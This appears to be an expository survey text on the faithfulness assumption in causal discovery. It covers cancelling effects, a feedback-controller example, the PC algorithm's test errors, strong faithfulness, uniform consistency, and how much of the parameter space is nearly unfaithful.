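In *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery*, Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler (2026) make the same case for genes and engineered systems. In their schematic example, gene A affects gene C both directly and through gene B, and B compensates so that C stays stable even when something suppresses A. They consider such cancellations "very likely" in practice, and propose looking for causal links with experiments instead of independence tests.

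People can also balance effects on purpose. Nancy Cartwright and Kevin Hoover raised this possibility for economic and social policy, and Weinberger (2017), in *Faithfulness, Coordination and Causal Coincidences*, discusses an example. A city improves its roads, which leads people to drive faster, and it hires just enough police to keep traffic deaths from rising. Suppose better roads directly reduce deaths by 0.3 and each unit of speeding adds 0.5. The city then needs enough police to hold the effect of the roads on speeding at 0.6, so that the increase in deaths from speeding (0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3) cancels the direct reduction. If it succeeds, road quality and deaths are uncorrelated.

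### A worked example: the feedback controller

A feedback controller holds some quantity near a set value despite outside influences, as a thermostat does with room temperature. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulates a very simple one. Let Y be the controlled quantity, measured as its deviation from the set value, D the outside disturbance and O the controller's output. Then

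Y = O + D,  dO/dt = −100·Y

The output falls while Y is positive and rises while Y is negative. If D jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there, Y also jumps to 1 and then decays as e^(−100t), so less than 1% of the deviation remains after 0.05 seconds. Kennaway lets D vary smoothly and at random, with no correlation between values a second or more apart, and records the values every millisecond for 1,000 seconds.

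| Pair | Direct causal link | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Output O and controlled quantity Y | Yes, in both directions | 0.002 |
| Disturbance D and controlled quantity Y | Yes | 0.043 |
| Disturbance D and output O | No, only through Y | −0.999 |

The correlations are close to zero exactly where there is a direct link, and close to −1 where there is none. We can derive all three from the equations. Since Y is the rate of change of O divided by −100, the average of O·Y over a run of T seconds is

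−(O(T)² − O(0)²) / (200·T)

O stays within bounds, so this average shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer, even though O and Y affect each other. Since D = Y − O, the covariance of D and Y is the variance of Y minus the covariance of O and Y. The covariance of O and Y is nearly zero, so the correlation of D and Y is approximately the standard deviation of Y divided by that of D. In the simulation, the controller reduces the standard deviation of Y to 1/23.2 of that of D, which gives a correlation of 0.043. The same algebra gives a correlation of −0.999 between D and O.

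If we gave PC a few hundred snapshots of the three variables, taken far enough apart to be independent, it would usually delete the lines from Y to O and from Y to D in the first round. It would then return only a line between D and O, which have no direct link. A test of Y and D with O held fixed would show a perfect relation, because Y = O + D, but PC never runs that test after deleting the line between Y and D.

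Changing the parameters does not remove the cancellation either. Doubling the gain from 100 to 200 makes the controller faster and roughly halves the correlation between D and Y. If the output's effect is halved, so that Y = 0.5·O + D, O settles near −2D instead of −D, and Y still stays near zero. A small change to one coefficient destroys the cancellation in the three-variable model, but here the controller restores it.

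The controller is not a literal counterexample to faithfulness as defined for DAGs, because O and Y influence each other, which creates a cycle in the graph. But over periods much longer than the controller's reaction time, it behaves like the familiar triangle in which D affects Y both directly and through O. If O's effect on Y is b, O's response to D is about −1/b, so the indirect effect is about −1 whatever the value of b. Boeken and colleagues give a household example in which opening a window cools a room but also makes the thermostat turn up the heating, so the temperature does not change.

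Kennaway treats correlations below about 0.05 as indistinguishable from zero, because unrelated disturbances of this kind produce chance correlations with a standard deviation of 0.023 over a run of this length. But by the calculation above, the true correlation between D and Y is small and positive, so enough data would distinguish it from zero. Only the correlation between O and Y goes to zero in the long run.

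Cause and effect can stay correlated in a system that settles into an equilibrium. Kennaway notes that if we push slowly on a ball in a bowl, its displacement is proportional to the force, so the two remain correlated. An integrating controller, by contrast, keeps adjusting its output until the deviation is gone.

### Replies to the design objection

Judea Pearl calls faithfulness "stability". A model is stable if every independence in its distribution would hold under any other parameter values. Andersen takes stability to be a stronger condition than faithfulness, one that Pearl and James Woodward use to set aside independences that depend on special values. Weinberger knows of no case in which the two conditions differ, and on Pearl's definition they are equivalent. Every DAG has some faithful parameter setting, so an independence that holds under all settings must correspond to a d-separation.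 So calling a cancellation unstable gives no further reason to think it is rare.

Pearl does offer such a reason. He holds that the mechanisms in a causal model are autonomous, so that each can change without the others. Their parameters then vary independently as conditions change, and an exact equality between them will rarely occur. Weinberger replies that independence makes a cancellation coincidental, but not necessarily rare. If two independent coins each land heads 90% of the time, both landing heads is a coincidence, but it happens on 81% of throws.

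The controller is a harder case for Pearl's argument. Its gain and the effectiveness of its output can change independently, as autonomy requires, yet the correlation between D and Y stays small. Autonomy rules out a fixed relation between the arrows of the triangle, but those arrows only summarise the loop.

Steel (2006), in *Homogeneity, selection, and the faithfulness condition*, responds to Cartwright and Hoover. According to Weinberger, Steel argues that wanting two effects to cancel does not guarantee that they will. Some process must push the parameters towards the balancing values ("selection"), and nothing else can scatter them at random ("homogeneity"). The city in the example might aim for an effect of 0.6 on speeding and get 0.65, because it cannot predict exactly how drivers will respond.

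This reply works against exact cancellation. But at 0.65, the total effect of the roads on deaths is 0.325 − 0.3 = 0.025, which few studies could detect. Steel accepts that near-cancellation can't be neglected the way exact cancellation can. He claims that Cartwright and Hoover's examples don't produce even near-cancellation without further assumptions. Those assumptions seem quite plausible for a thermostat or a sea slug.

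Weinberger's own defence starts from the question of where the coordination comes from. Suppose one variable, A, determines how strongly the roads affect speeding, and another, B, determines how strongly roads and speeding affect deaths. If the parameters are coordinated, A and B are dependent, and by the Markov condition that dependence needs an explanation. Either one causes the other, or they share a cause, or the data come from a sample selected on a common effect. In the first two cases, the triangle leaves out a common cause of speeding and deaths. In the roads example, the common cause is B, the factors that make roads and speeding more or less deadly. These factors affect deaths and also influence how many police the city hires, which affects speeding.

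Evolution acts like sample selection. Running heats the body but also causes sweating, which cools it. Animals in which these two effects were badly matched did not survive, so studying living animals in effect conditions on survival. If the animals that died were included, the effects would no longer cancel on average.

On this view, a coordinated cancellation already violates another assumption of discovery methods, either that there are no unmeasured common causes or that there is no selection bias. The argument seems to identify the problem correctly, but it is little help to someone who has data only on survivors. Weinberger grants that researchers often lack the variables they would need. He also assumes that cancellation is never necessary, so that the larger model includes some circumstances in which the effects do not cancel.

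He suggests that a faithful model is still preferable when cancellations are coincidental, because its structure alone implies the observed independences, whereas an unfaithful model also needs special parameter values. This is a reasonable way to choose between hypotheses, but it favours the false collider over the true graph in the cancellation example from the previous section.

### Finer measurements

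Since a controller takes time to react, faster measurements might catch the effect before it disappears. Andersen gives the example of a process that returns to equilibrium within 50 milliseconds. An instrument that takes a reading every 500 milliseconds would miss the disturbance.

Kennaway's table uses readings one millisecond apart, so fast sampling is not enough unless the analysis also uses the order of the readings. Over one millisecond the output O changes by about −0.1·Y, so Y is almost perfectly correlated with the next change in O, although it is uncorrelated with O itself. With readings more than a second apart, even this correlation is close to zero. Kennaway finds the same loss of information in a simpler system without feedback. The current through a capacitor is proportional to the rate of change of the voltage across it, so the voltage determines the current. But when he samples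 a randomly varying voltage and its current at long intervals, a plot of one against the other shows no visible relationship.

Intermediate measurements can help too. Weinberger describes a version of the road example in which the city works by trial and error. Deaths rise after the improvements, so the city hires police and keeps adjusting until deaths return to their old level. Road quality is then independent of the final number of deaths but not of the number in the first year, so a researcher would need yearly figures to see the effect.

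Andersen accepts that better measurements could expose many cancellations. But she argues that choosing those measurements usually requires knowing which variables are connected and how fast they respond, which is much of what the researcher is trying to find out.

### A justification that does not depend on rarity

Lin and Zhang (2018), in *How to Tackle an Extremely Hard Learning Problem*, point out that infinitely many assumptions fail only on a set of measure zero, so the measure-zero argument cannot explain why we should adopt faithfulness rather than one of the others. They ask what a discovery method could still achieve assuming only the Markov condition and independent samples from the same distribution.

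No causal discovery method can find the right equivalence class in every case. For example, the cancelling triangle from the previous section has the same distribution as the collider X1 → X2 ← X3. Any method gives the same answers for both, so if it converges to the truth for one, it fails for the other, and we have to choose which one to give up.

Lin and Zhang propose two requirements for a method:

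- Convergence almost everywhere: for each equivalence class, the method converges to the truth except on a nowhere dense set of distributions. Such a set has gaps in every neighbourhood, however small.
- Local uniformity: wherever the method converges, it also converges for all sufficiently similar distributions in the same class, and one sample size is enough to keep the error probability low for all of them.

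For variables with finitely many values, they prove that some method meets both requirements, and that no other method converges in all the same cases and more. They also prove that any method that meets both requirements can converge to the truth only if the true graph is "Pearl-minimal". This means that no other graph implies all the independences that the true graph implies, plus more that also hold in the distribution. Pearl-minimality is weaker than faithfulness but stronger than the minimality of the previous section, which only forbids removable arrows. The cancelling triangle satisfies the weaker minimality condition but not Pearl's, because the triangle implies no independences and the collider implies the one that holds.

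This example illustrates the core of the proof. Let P be the shared distribution. Suppose a method meets both requirements and converges to the triangle's class when the triangle is the true graph and the distribution is P.

1. By local uniformity, it also converges to the triangle's class whenever the triangle is true and the distribution is close enough to P.
2. By convergence almost everywhere, there is a distribution P′ that close to P for which the method converges to the collider when the collider is true.
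3. The triangle implies no independences, so it is compatible with every distribution, including P′.
4. If the triangle is true and the distribution is P′, the method must therefore converge to the triangle's class by step 1. But the data look exactly as they would if the collider were true, so by step 2 it converges to the collider, which is a contradiction.

The method must therefore not return the triangle at P. The distributions possible under the collider are a subset of those possible under the triangle, and most of the triangle's distributions fall outside that subset.

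Full faithfulness needs one more assumption, that the distribution is faithful to some graph, not necessarily the true one. Unlike faithfulness itself, this can be tested from the data. Lin and Zhang prove that, under this assumption, a method that meets both requirements and cannot be extended to further cases converges to the truth exactly when the distribution is faithful to the true graph. In the published version, *On Learning Causal Structures from Non-Experimental Data Without Any Faithfulness Assumption* (2020), they call convergence for all faithful networks "a requirement, not an option".

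This is a better argument than the one from rarity, because it explains why a method should behave as if something like faithfulness were true even if cancellations are common. But it gives no reason to believe the resulting graph in a particular case. A method that follows Lin and Zhang's advice will still infer that thrombosis causes pregnancy if the two effects of the pills cancel exactly. Their uniformity is also only local, and the neighbourhood in which one sample size is enough can be extremely small. They note that no single sample size works for all distributions, even if one assumes faithfulness.

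## Why being close to unfaithful is enough to cause errors

With real data, PC treats any estimated correlation below its test's cut-off as zero. This includes small correlations that come from real dependence, such as those left when two strong effects almost cancel.

### How a test turns a weak dependence into a missing edge

The statistic in Fisher's test is z = √(n − s − 3) · artanh(r), where r is the sample partial correlation and s is the number of conditioning variables. If the true partial correlation is ρ, then z is approximately normal with standard deviation 1 and mean √(n − s − 3) · artanh(ρ). For small ρ, artanh(ρ) is almost equal to ρ.

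When ρ is zero, z falls outside ±1.96 in 5% of samples, so a 5% test has a known rate of false alarms. Its rate of missed dependences depends on ρ and the sample size. The probability of detecting a real dependence is the test's power.

A non-significant result normally means the data are inconclusive. With 500 samples and a sample correlation of 0.045, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.04 to 0.13, so zero is one of many values compatible with the data. PC has no way to record an inconclusive result, so it treats the result as independence and deletes the line.

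PC keeps the edge between two variables only if every test of that pair is significant. If one of the two variables has six other neighbours, those neighbours alone provide 64 possible conditioning sets. This is why Zhalama, Zhang and Mayer (2016), in *Weakening faithfulness*, describe PC as very sensitive to failures of adjacency-faithfulness. They add that a dependence can cause the same problem if it is too weak to distinguish from independence at a moderate sample size.

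### A near-cancellation with no small coefficient

In the three-variable model, let a12 = 0.8, a23 = 0.5 and a13 = −0.35. The indirect effect of X1 on X3 is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 and the direct effect is −0.35, so the total effect is 0.05. Substituting the equation for X2 into the equation for X3 gives X3 = 0.05·X1 + 0.5·e2 + e3, and therefore

var(X3) = 0.05² + 0.5² + 1 = 1.2525

ρ(X1, X3) = 0.05 / √1.2525 ≈ 0.0447

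With 500 samples and no conditioning variables, the mean of z is √497 × 0.0447 ≈ 1.00. The test misses the dependence if z lands between −1.96 and 1.96. If Φ is the standard normal distribution function, the probability of this is

Φ(1.96 − 1.00) − Φ(−1.96 − 1.00) ≈ 0.83

For 80% power, the mean of z must be about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80, which requires

n ≈ 3 + (2.80 / 0.0447)² ≈ 3,900

The other correlations and partial correlations in this model are all at least 0.26 in absolute value, and a sample of 500 is nearly always enough to detect them. In about 83% of such samples, PC therefore makes the same mistake as with an exact cancellation and returns the collider X1 → X2 ← X3.

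The partial correlation of X1 and X3 given X2 is −0.26, which is clearly different from zero. This does not help rule out the collider, because the collider also implies that X1 and X3 are dependent given X2. The only evidence against the collider is the correlation of 0.045 between X1 and X3.

Averin and colleagues point out that analysts can affect the tests' accuracy by choosing the test, the significance level and the sample size. Changing the level does not help much here. At a 1% level, the test misses the dependence in about 94% of samples. At a 20% level, it still misses the dependence in about 60%, and it also retains a fifth of the truly independent pairs in each round of testing.

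Score-based search has the same problem. With 500 observations, BIC scores the triangle above the collider only if the sample correlation of X1 and X3 exceeds about 0.11 in absolute value. It therefore scores the collider, which is the wrong graph, higher in about 93% of samples.

### Pointwise and uniform consistency

For this model, 10,000 samples would reduce the chance of missing the dependence to below 1%. But the sample size we need depends on how close the cancellation is to exact, and we don't know that in advance. In the table, a12 = 0.8 and a23 = 0.5 throughout, and only a13 changes.

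| a13 | Total effect of X1 on X3 | Missed at 500 samples | Samples for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | 0.10 | 49% | 990 |
| −0.35 | 0.05 | 83% | 3,900 |
| −0.39 | 0.01 | 95% | 98,000 |
| −0.399 | 0.001 | 95% | 9.8 million |

Detecting a total effect one tenth as large takes about a hundred times as many samples. For any nonzero effect, some sample size is large enough, but no single sample size is large enough for all nonzero effects.

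Being close to unfaithful is enough to cause errors because of the difference between pointwise and uniform consistency. For a distribution P in some class, let errₙ(P) be the probability that a method gives a wrong answer on n samples from P.

- Pointwise consistency: for each P in the class, errₙ(P) goes to zero as n grows.
- Uniform consistency: the largest value of errₙ(P) over the whole class goes to zero as n grows. (Strictly, this is the supremum, since there may be no largest value.)

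*Uniform consistency in causal inference* (Robins, Scheines and colleagues, 2003) explains the practical difference between uniform and pointwise consistency. Suppose we want the error probability to be below 5%. If a method is uniformly consistent, some sample size guarantees this whatever the true distribution is. If it is only pointwise consistent, the required sample size depends on the true distribution, which is what we are trying to learn about.

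PC is pointwise consistent for faithful normal distributions, but only if the significance level shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. At a fixed 5% level, some errors persist however large the sample is. If the true graph is a collider, for example, the test wrongly rejects the independence of its two causes in 5% of samples. *PAIR-CI* (2026), a paper on independence testing with incomplete data, corrects its own submitted version on this point.

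Pointwise consistency is also easy to obtain. In *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards*, Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026) describe how to make almost any method pointwise consistent by running it alongside GES, which already has this property, and returning whichever of the two graphs has the better BIC score. This works even if the added method guesses at random, so pointwise consistency is little evidence of how well a method works on 500 samples.

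### Why faithfulness does not give uniform consistency

Robins and colleagues prove that no method can be uniformly consistent under the Markov condition and faithfulness alone. Their proof for the case without unmeasured variables uses four binary variables, but the same argument works for the three-variable model:

1. Let P be the distribution with an exact cancellation, a13 = −0.4. It is faithful to the collider X1 → X2 ← X3, so a consistent method must return the collider for large samples from P. Suppose it does so with probability at least 95% at some sample size n.
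2. Let Pₜ be the distribution with a13 = −0.4 + t, for a small positive t. Nothing cancels exactly, so Pₜ is faithful to the triangle.
3. The two models differ only by a term t·X1 in the equation for X3. The total variation distance between n samples from P and n samples from Pₜ is therefore at most t·√n / 2. (The Kullback–Leibler divergence is t²/2 per sample, and Pinsker's inequality converts it into this bound.)
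4. Choose t = 0.1/√n. The distance is then at most 0.05, so on n samples from Pₜ the method returns the collider with probability at least 90%, although the triangle is the true graph.
5. We can do this for every n at which the method has become reliable on P. The method's worst-case error over all faithful distributions therefore never goes to zero.

At 500 samples, t is about 0.0045, and at a million it is 0.0001. A large enough sample reveals the difference for any fixed t, but at every sample size some values of t are too small to detect.

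The argument makes no assumption about how the method works, so it applies to independence tests, Bayesian methods and scores such as BIC. A method that may answer "no conclusion" can avoid the error in step 4 only if it also avoids returning the collider on data from P, even when the collider is the true graph and the sample is huge.

Most of the paper concerns a different problem, where the time order is known but there may be an unmeasured common cause. In one example, X is the number of cigarettes someone smokes in a year, Y is a later measure of disease, and Z is an unmeasured cause of both. With all variables standardized, Z affects X with weight 0.9 and Y with weight −0.8, while X affects Y with weight 0.72. Since 0.72 + 0.9 × (−0.8) = 0, smoking and disease are uncorrelated even though smoking has a large effect on disease. Faithfulness rules out this exact cancellation but not near-cancellations.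 Testing for an effect by testing for a correlation is therefore pointwise consistent but not uniformly consistent. In a randomized experiment, Z no longer influences X, and uniformly consistent tests of the effect exist.

These results concern only the worst cases, which become rarer as the sample grows but may still cover a wide range of values at the sample size a researcher has. The values of a13 that cause trouble lie in a band around −0.4 whose width shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so the band's probability under any fixed prior density goes to zero. Robins and colleagues agree that Bayesian methods with a fixed smooth prior converge in this weaker sense. With a sample of 500, however, the power to detect the correlation between X1 and X3 is below 80% for every a13 between about −0.54 and −0.26.

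Methods that rely on other assumptions also have trouble when those assumptions nearly fail. According to *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026), a review of such methods, non-Gaussian noise can be arbitrarily close to Gaussian, and nonlinear mechanisms can be arbitrarily close to linear. In both cases, the information that identifies the graph can become too weak to use at the available sample size.

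### Strong faithfulness

Zhang and Spirtes (2003), in *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference*, exclude the problematic distributions by assumption. A normal distribution is λ-strong-faithful to a DAG if, for all variables X and Y and every set S of other variables,

S does not d-separate X and Y ⇔ |ρ(X, Y | S)| > λ

where λ is a constant between 0 and 1. Together with the Markov condition, this means that every partial correlation is either exactly zero or larger than λ in absolute value. With λ = 0, the definition is ordinary faithfulness. The smallest partial correlation in the near-cancellation example is 0.0447, so that distribution is λ-strong-faithful for λ = 0.04 but not for λ = 0.05.

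Zhang and Spirtes prove that, for any fixed λ above zero, uniformly consistent discovery of the equivalence class is possible under the Markov condition and λ-strong faithfulness. Constraint-based algorithms such as PC achieve it without modification.

Suppose we know λ and treat a partial correlation as zero when its estimate is below λ/2. The true value is either zero or above λ, so a test gives the wrong answer only if the estimate is off by more than λ/2. The probability of this is at most about 2·exp(−nλ²/8). Three variables require at most six tests. If λ = 0.1, about 2,800 samples are enough to keep the probability of any error across the six tests under 5% for every distribution in the class. If λ = 0.04, which is small enough to include the near-cancelling triangle, about 17,400 samples are needed.

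We can also let λ shrink as the sample grows. With a fixed number of variables, the error bound goes to zero as long as nλ² goes to infinity, that is, as long as λ shrinks more slowly than 1/√n. Uhler and colleagues summarize the condition as λ of order 1/√n. This rate is best treated as a boundary, because a correlation of exactly 1/√n stays hard to detect at every sample size. In the near-cancellation example, the correlation of 0.0447 equals 1/√500, and a 5% test misses it 83% of the time.

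With many variables, PC runs many more tests and each must be more reliable. If p is the number of variables and no variable has more than deg neighbours, there are at most about p^(deg + 2) tests. The probability of an error in any of them is small only if nλ²/8 is larger than (deg + 2)·log p, which gives

λ of order √(deg · log p / n)

Uhler and colleagues derive this rate from the work of Kalisch and Bühlmann, who proved that PC is consistent even when the number of variables grows as any fixed power of the sample size, provided the graph is sparse enough. With 500 samples and 100 variables that each have at most five neighbours, the expression equals 0.21, while 1/√n is 0.045. These figures omit constant factors, but they show how much stronger the assumption becomes in larger graphs.

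PC does not need every partial correlation to be large. Uhler and colleagues define a restricted version of this requirement that applies only to adjacent pairs and to the ends of unshielded triples, with conditioning sets no larger than deg. Its two parts are the quantitative counterparts of adjacency-faithfulness and orientation-faithfulness. Uhler and colleagues argue that the restricted condition is sufficient for PC to be consistent and, apart from a few conditioning sets that PC might never use, also necessary.

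For some graphs, no distribution can satisfy λ-strong-faithfulness if λ is too large. Zhang and Spirtes give the example of three independent causes of one variable. The squares of their correlations with it cannot add up to more than 1, so the three correlations cannot all exceed √3/3, or about 0.58, in absolute value.

We can refute strong faithfulness for a given λ from data, for example by showing that a partial correlation is clearly above zero but below λ, but we cannot confirm it, because a partial correlation that looks like zero might be a tiny nonzero value. The measure-zero argument cannot justify the assumption either, since the violations fill a region with positive and often large volume. Zhang and Spirtes observe that, for any prior with a density, a small enough λ makes the probability of a violation as small as we like. But the required sample size grows in proportion to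 1/λ², so reducing λ also weakens the guarantee.

All of this depends on the data being normal, which makes Fisher's test uniformly consistent for each partial correlation. Robins and colleagues point out that, without further assumptions, even a single conditional independence has no uniformly consistent test if the conditioning variable is continuous or has many levels. Errors can then occur even if the graph contains no near-cancellation.

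### Weak edges and near-cancellations

A partial correlation can be small because an arrow is weak or because strong effects nearly cancel. λ-strong faithfulness rules out both cases, but they have very different consequences for someone using the graph.

If a12 = 0 and a13 = 0.05, with a23 still 0.5, X1 has only a weak direct effect on X3, and X2 is a cause of X3 that is independent of X1. The variance of X3 is again 1.2525 and its correlation with X1 is again 0.0447, so the test misses the correlation equally often.

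| | Weak edge | Near-cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| a12, a13, a23 | 0, 0.05, 0.5 | 0.8, −0.35, 0.5 |
| X1–X3 correlation missed at 500 samples | 83% | 83% |
| Usual output of PC | X2 – X3, with X1 unconnected | X1 → X2 ← X3 |
| Total effect of X1 on X3 | 0.05; output implies 0 | 0.05; output implies 0 |
| Effect of X1 on X3 with X2 held fixed | 0.05; output implies 0 | −0.35; output implies 0 |
| Effect of X2 on X3 | 0.5; output leaves direction open | 0.5; output implies 0 |

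If we only want to know how changing X1 affects X3 when everything else responds as usual, the error is 0.05 in both cases. For any other question, the near-cancellation is much worse. A researcher would wrongly conclude that changing X2 has no effect on X3, and would miss X1's direct effect of −0.35 on X3, which appears whenever something stops X2 from responding. In the birth control example, women who cannot become pregnant get the direct effect of the pills on thrombosis without the offsetting effect.

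Spirtes and Zhang (2014), in *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption*, point out that every missing arrow is an error if the goal is to recover the whole graph, but leaving out a very weak one does little harm if the goal is to estimate the strengths of the arrows. They doubt that uniform consistency for the whole graph is possible without something like strong faithfulness, but estimating strengths allows weaker assumptions.

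Zhang and Spirtes had already proposed one such assumption in 2003, the k-Constraint. It requires that

|ρ(X, Y | S)| ≥ k · |μ(X, Y)|

for every pair of variables and every conditioning set, where μ(X, Y) is the standardized coefficient of the arrow between X and Y, and k is a small positive constant. In other words, a small partial correlation must mean a small direct effect. The weak-edge model satisfies this for every k up to 1. In the near-cancelling model, the correlation of X1 and X3 is only a seventh of the standardized coefficient, so it violates the condition for any k above 1/7. Zhang and Spirtes note that social scientists often drop insignificant variables from a regression and interpret the remaining coefficients causally. A charitable reading is that they are assuming something like the k-Constraint. The later k-triangle-faithfulness assumption applies a similar requirement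 only to triangles.

Weak edges can still cause errors if they determine the direction of a strong one. Zhang and Spirtes consider the graph X1 → X3 ← X2 with an additional arrow X3 → X4. PC can orient the arrow from X3 to X4 only because it finds the collider at X3. If both arrows into X3 are very weak, the data look almost the same as data from another graph, in which X4 causes X3. The effect of X3 on X4 could then be large or zero. Zhang and Spirtes prove that, under the k-Constraint, no uniformly consistent test always gives a definite answer in this case. They propose also testing whether the two arrows into X3 are strong enough, and returning "no conclusion" if they are not. *How long must an honest confidence interval be after causal discovery* (2026) examines how much uncertainty such edges add to an estimated effect.

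## How much of the parameter space is close to unfaithful

The distributions that violate λ-strong faithfulness fill a region with positive volume, so its size matters. Uhler and colleagues studied this size for linear models with normal noise. They set every noise variance to one and drew each coefficient independently and uniformly between −1 and 1. The possible models then form a cube with one dimension per arrow, and the fraction of the cube that violates the condition is the probability that a randomly drawn model does.

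Detecting a correlation of 0.1 with 80% power takes about 790 samples, and detecting one of 0.001 takes 7.8 million. With several hundred samples, the relevant tolerance is therefore about 0.1, and few datasets are large enough to justify a tolerance of 0.001.

### Surfaces in the cube of coefficients

In the three-variable model, each of the six covariances and conditional covariances is zero on a surface in a three-dimensional cube. Three of the surfaces are planes on which one coefficient is zero. The other three are curved and correspond to the possible cancellations. Two of these are defined by polynomials of degree two and one by a polynomial of degree three. A tolerance of λ thickens each surface into a layer that contains every model whose corresponding partial correlation is at most λ in absolute value.

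For small λ, the layer around a12 = 0 fills a fraction λ of the cube, and the layer around a12 = a13·a23 fills about 1.37λ. Lin, Uhler and colleagues derive the integral for the second fraction in *Hypersurfaces and their singularities in partial correlation testing* (2012), but they print its value as 5.48, which omits a factor of 1/4. The same calculation for the other surfaces brings the total to about 6.7λ. After subtracting the overlaps, about 6% of three-variable models violate strong faithfulness at λ = 0.01.

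The number of surfaces grows quickly with the number of variables. With p variables there are p(p − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair has 2^(p − 2) conditioning sets. If every pair is adjacent, this gives 6 surfaces for three variables, 80 for five and 11,520 for ten. Missing arrows reduce the number, because a pair that is d-separated by a conditioning set always has zero partial correlation given that set, so that combination does not count. A chain of ten variables still has 4,097 surfaces.

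The degree of the polynomials also grows with the number of variables. The covariance of two variables is a sum over the collider-free routes between them, and each route contributes the product of its coefficients. In a fully connected graph with p variables, one route runs from the second-to-last variable back to X1 through every variable in between, and then forward through them all to the last variable. Its product has 2p − 3 coefficients, which means 3 coefficients for three variables and 17 for ten.

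Uhler and colleagues use the number and degree of the polynomials to derive a general upper bound on the violating fraction. Crofton's formula limits the area of each surface in proportion to its degree, and the Łojasiewicz inequality limits the thickness of the layer around it. Adding up the layers gives the bound. It contains unknown constants, so nobody can evaluate it for a given graph, and an upper bound cannot show that the fraction is large. Lower bounds need a separate argument for each family of graphs, because a polynomial of high degree may have no real zeros and therefore no surface.

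### Lower bounds for three families of graphs

The simplest family is trees in which all arrows point away from a root. The lower bound follows from looking only at adjacent pairs:

1. Take an arrow from X to Y with coefficient a, and condition on the parent of X, or on nothing if X is the root. The remaining variance of X is one.
2. The partial correlation of X and Y is then a/√(1 + a²), which is smaller than a in absolute value.
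3. If |a| ≤ λ, the model therefore violates λ-strong faithfulness. Since a is uniform between −1 and 1, this has probability λ.
4. A tree on p variables has p − 1 arrows with independent coefficients. The probability that none of them is this small is (1 − λ)^(p − 1).

The violating fraction is therefore at least 1 − (1 − λ)^(p − 1).

Uhler and colleagues compare this to ordinary regression. A method that selects the variables with nonzero coefficients also needs each of those coefficients to exceed some threshold, and the chance that at least one falls below it grows in the same way. If this bound were the only consideration, trees would be no harder than regression.

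In the second family, the skeleton forms a single closed loop. (The arrows still contain no directed cycle, and the three-variable triangle is the smallest example.) The third family consists of bipartite graphs in which one source affects p − 2 middle variables, and all of these affect one final variable. The lower bounds have the same form as for trees, with a different exponent N in 1 − (1 − λ)^N:

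- tree: N = p − 1
- single cycle: N = p + (p − 1)(p − 2)/2
- bipartite graph: N = (p − 2)·(2^(p − 3) + 1)

For ten variables, the bounds are as follows.

| Skeleton | N | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 9 | 0.61 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Single cycle | 46 | 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| Bipartite | 1,032 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 | 0.64 |

The bipartite graph has 16 arrows, so only 16 of its 1,032 surfaces are flat. On the other 1,016, a direct effect cancels an association created by conditioning on the final variable.

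The bounds for cycles and bipartite graphs have a weaker proof than the one for trees. Uhler and colleagues show that each surface has at least as much area as a coordinate plane, and then combine the layers with the same product formula they use for trees. That formula is correct for trees because the planes involve different coefficients and are therefore independent. The curved surfaces share coefficients, so their layers may overlap more than independent layers would. In the simulations, however, the bounds come close to the measured fractions, especially for bipartite graphs.

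The bounds also limit how many variables a dataset can support. Suppose λ shrinks at the rate √(deg · log p / n), as high-dimensional guarantees for PC require. For trees with a bounded number of neighbours, the lower bound then goes to zero only if p grows more slowly than √(n / log n). The limit is (n / log n)^(1/4) for single cycles and log n for bipartite graphs. Going from 10,000 to a million samples raises the expression for trees from 33 to 269, the one for cycles from 5.7 to 16, and the one for bipartite graphs only from 9.2 to 13.8. These rates omit constants, so only their growth is meaningful. The review *Algebraic Statistics in Practice* (2019) calls the logarithmic rate a real limitation for PC. Kalisch and Bühlmann's guarantee allows p to grow much faster, but it assumes strong faithfulness, which almost always fails at such rates when coefficients are uniformly distributed.

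### Simulations with random graphs

Most graphs belong to none of these families, so Uhler and colleagues also estimated the violating fraction by simulation. They generated 10,000 random DAGs for each combination of size (3, 5 or 10 variables) and density (between five and ten levels). For each graph they drew the coefficients uniformly between −1 and 1 and computed every partial correlation. They treated values below 10^−12 as exact zeros and checked whether the smallest remaining value was below λ.

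The violating fraction was high even for sparse graphs. With ten variables and an average of two neighbours each, it was nearly 1 at λ = 0.1, about 0.9 at λ = 0.01 and about 0.7 at λ = 0.001. It increased with graph density, and with the number of variables when the average number of neighbours stayed the same.

Arrows with small coefficients explain very little of the last figure. A ten-variable graph with two neighbours per variable has ten arrows on average, and the chance that at least one of their coefficients is below 0.001 in absolute value is about 1%. Most of the violations must therefore come from products of several coefficients or from cancellations.

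### Where surfaces cross

In the chain X1 → X2 → X3, the covariance of X1 and X3 is a12·a23. It is zero on two planes that cross where both coefficients are zero. The layer around these planes where the covariance is close to zero is thicker near the crossing, because both factors are small there and their product is even smaller. The condition |a12| ≤ 0.01 holds for 1% of coefficient pairs, but |a12·a23| ≤ 0.01 holds for 5.6%. For a threshold λ, the second fraction is λ·(1 − ln λ).

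A point where a surface crosses itself is an example of a singularity, a point at which the surface is not smooth. Lin and colleagues prove that, for small λ, the fraction of the cube in which a given partial correlation is at most λ is approximately

C · λ^ℓ · (−ln λ)^(m − 1)

where C, ℓ and m depend on the graph and the partial correlation. For a smooth surface, ℓ and m are both 1 and the fraction shrinks in proportion to λ. Singularities can lower ℓ or raise m, and either change makes the fraction shrink more slowly. Lin and colleagues computed both exponents for all 965 partial correlations in four-variable DAGs that are not zero by d-separation. Of these, 780 shrink in proportion to λ, 184 have extra logarithmic factors, and one has ℓ = 1/2.

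The exception occurs in the graph X1 → X3 ← X2 with an added arrow X3 → X4. The partial correlation of X1 and X2 given X4 is proportional to a13·a23·a34². For small λ, it is below λ in a fraction of about 4·√λ of the cube. At λ = 0.0001 this is about 4%, compared with 0.01% for a coordinate plane. Detecting correlations a hundred times smaller takes ten thousand times as many samples, but here that reduces the fraction only by a factor of ten.

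However, this violation does not harm PC. X1 and X2 are marginally independent, so PC normally removes the edge between them in the first round and never tests them conditional on X4.

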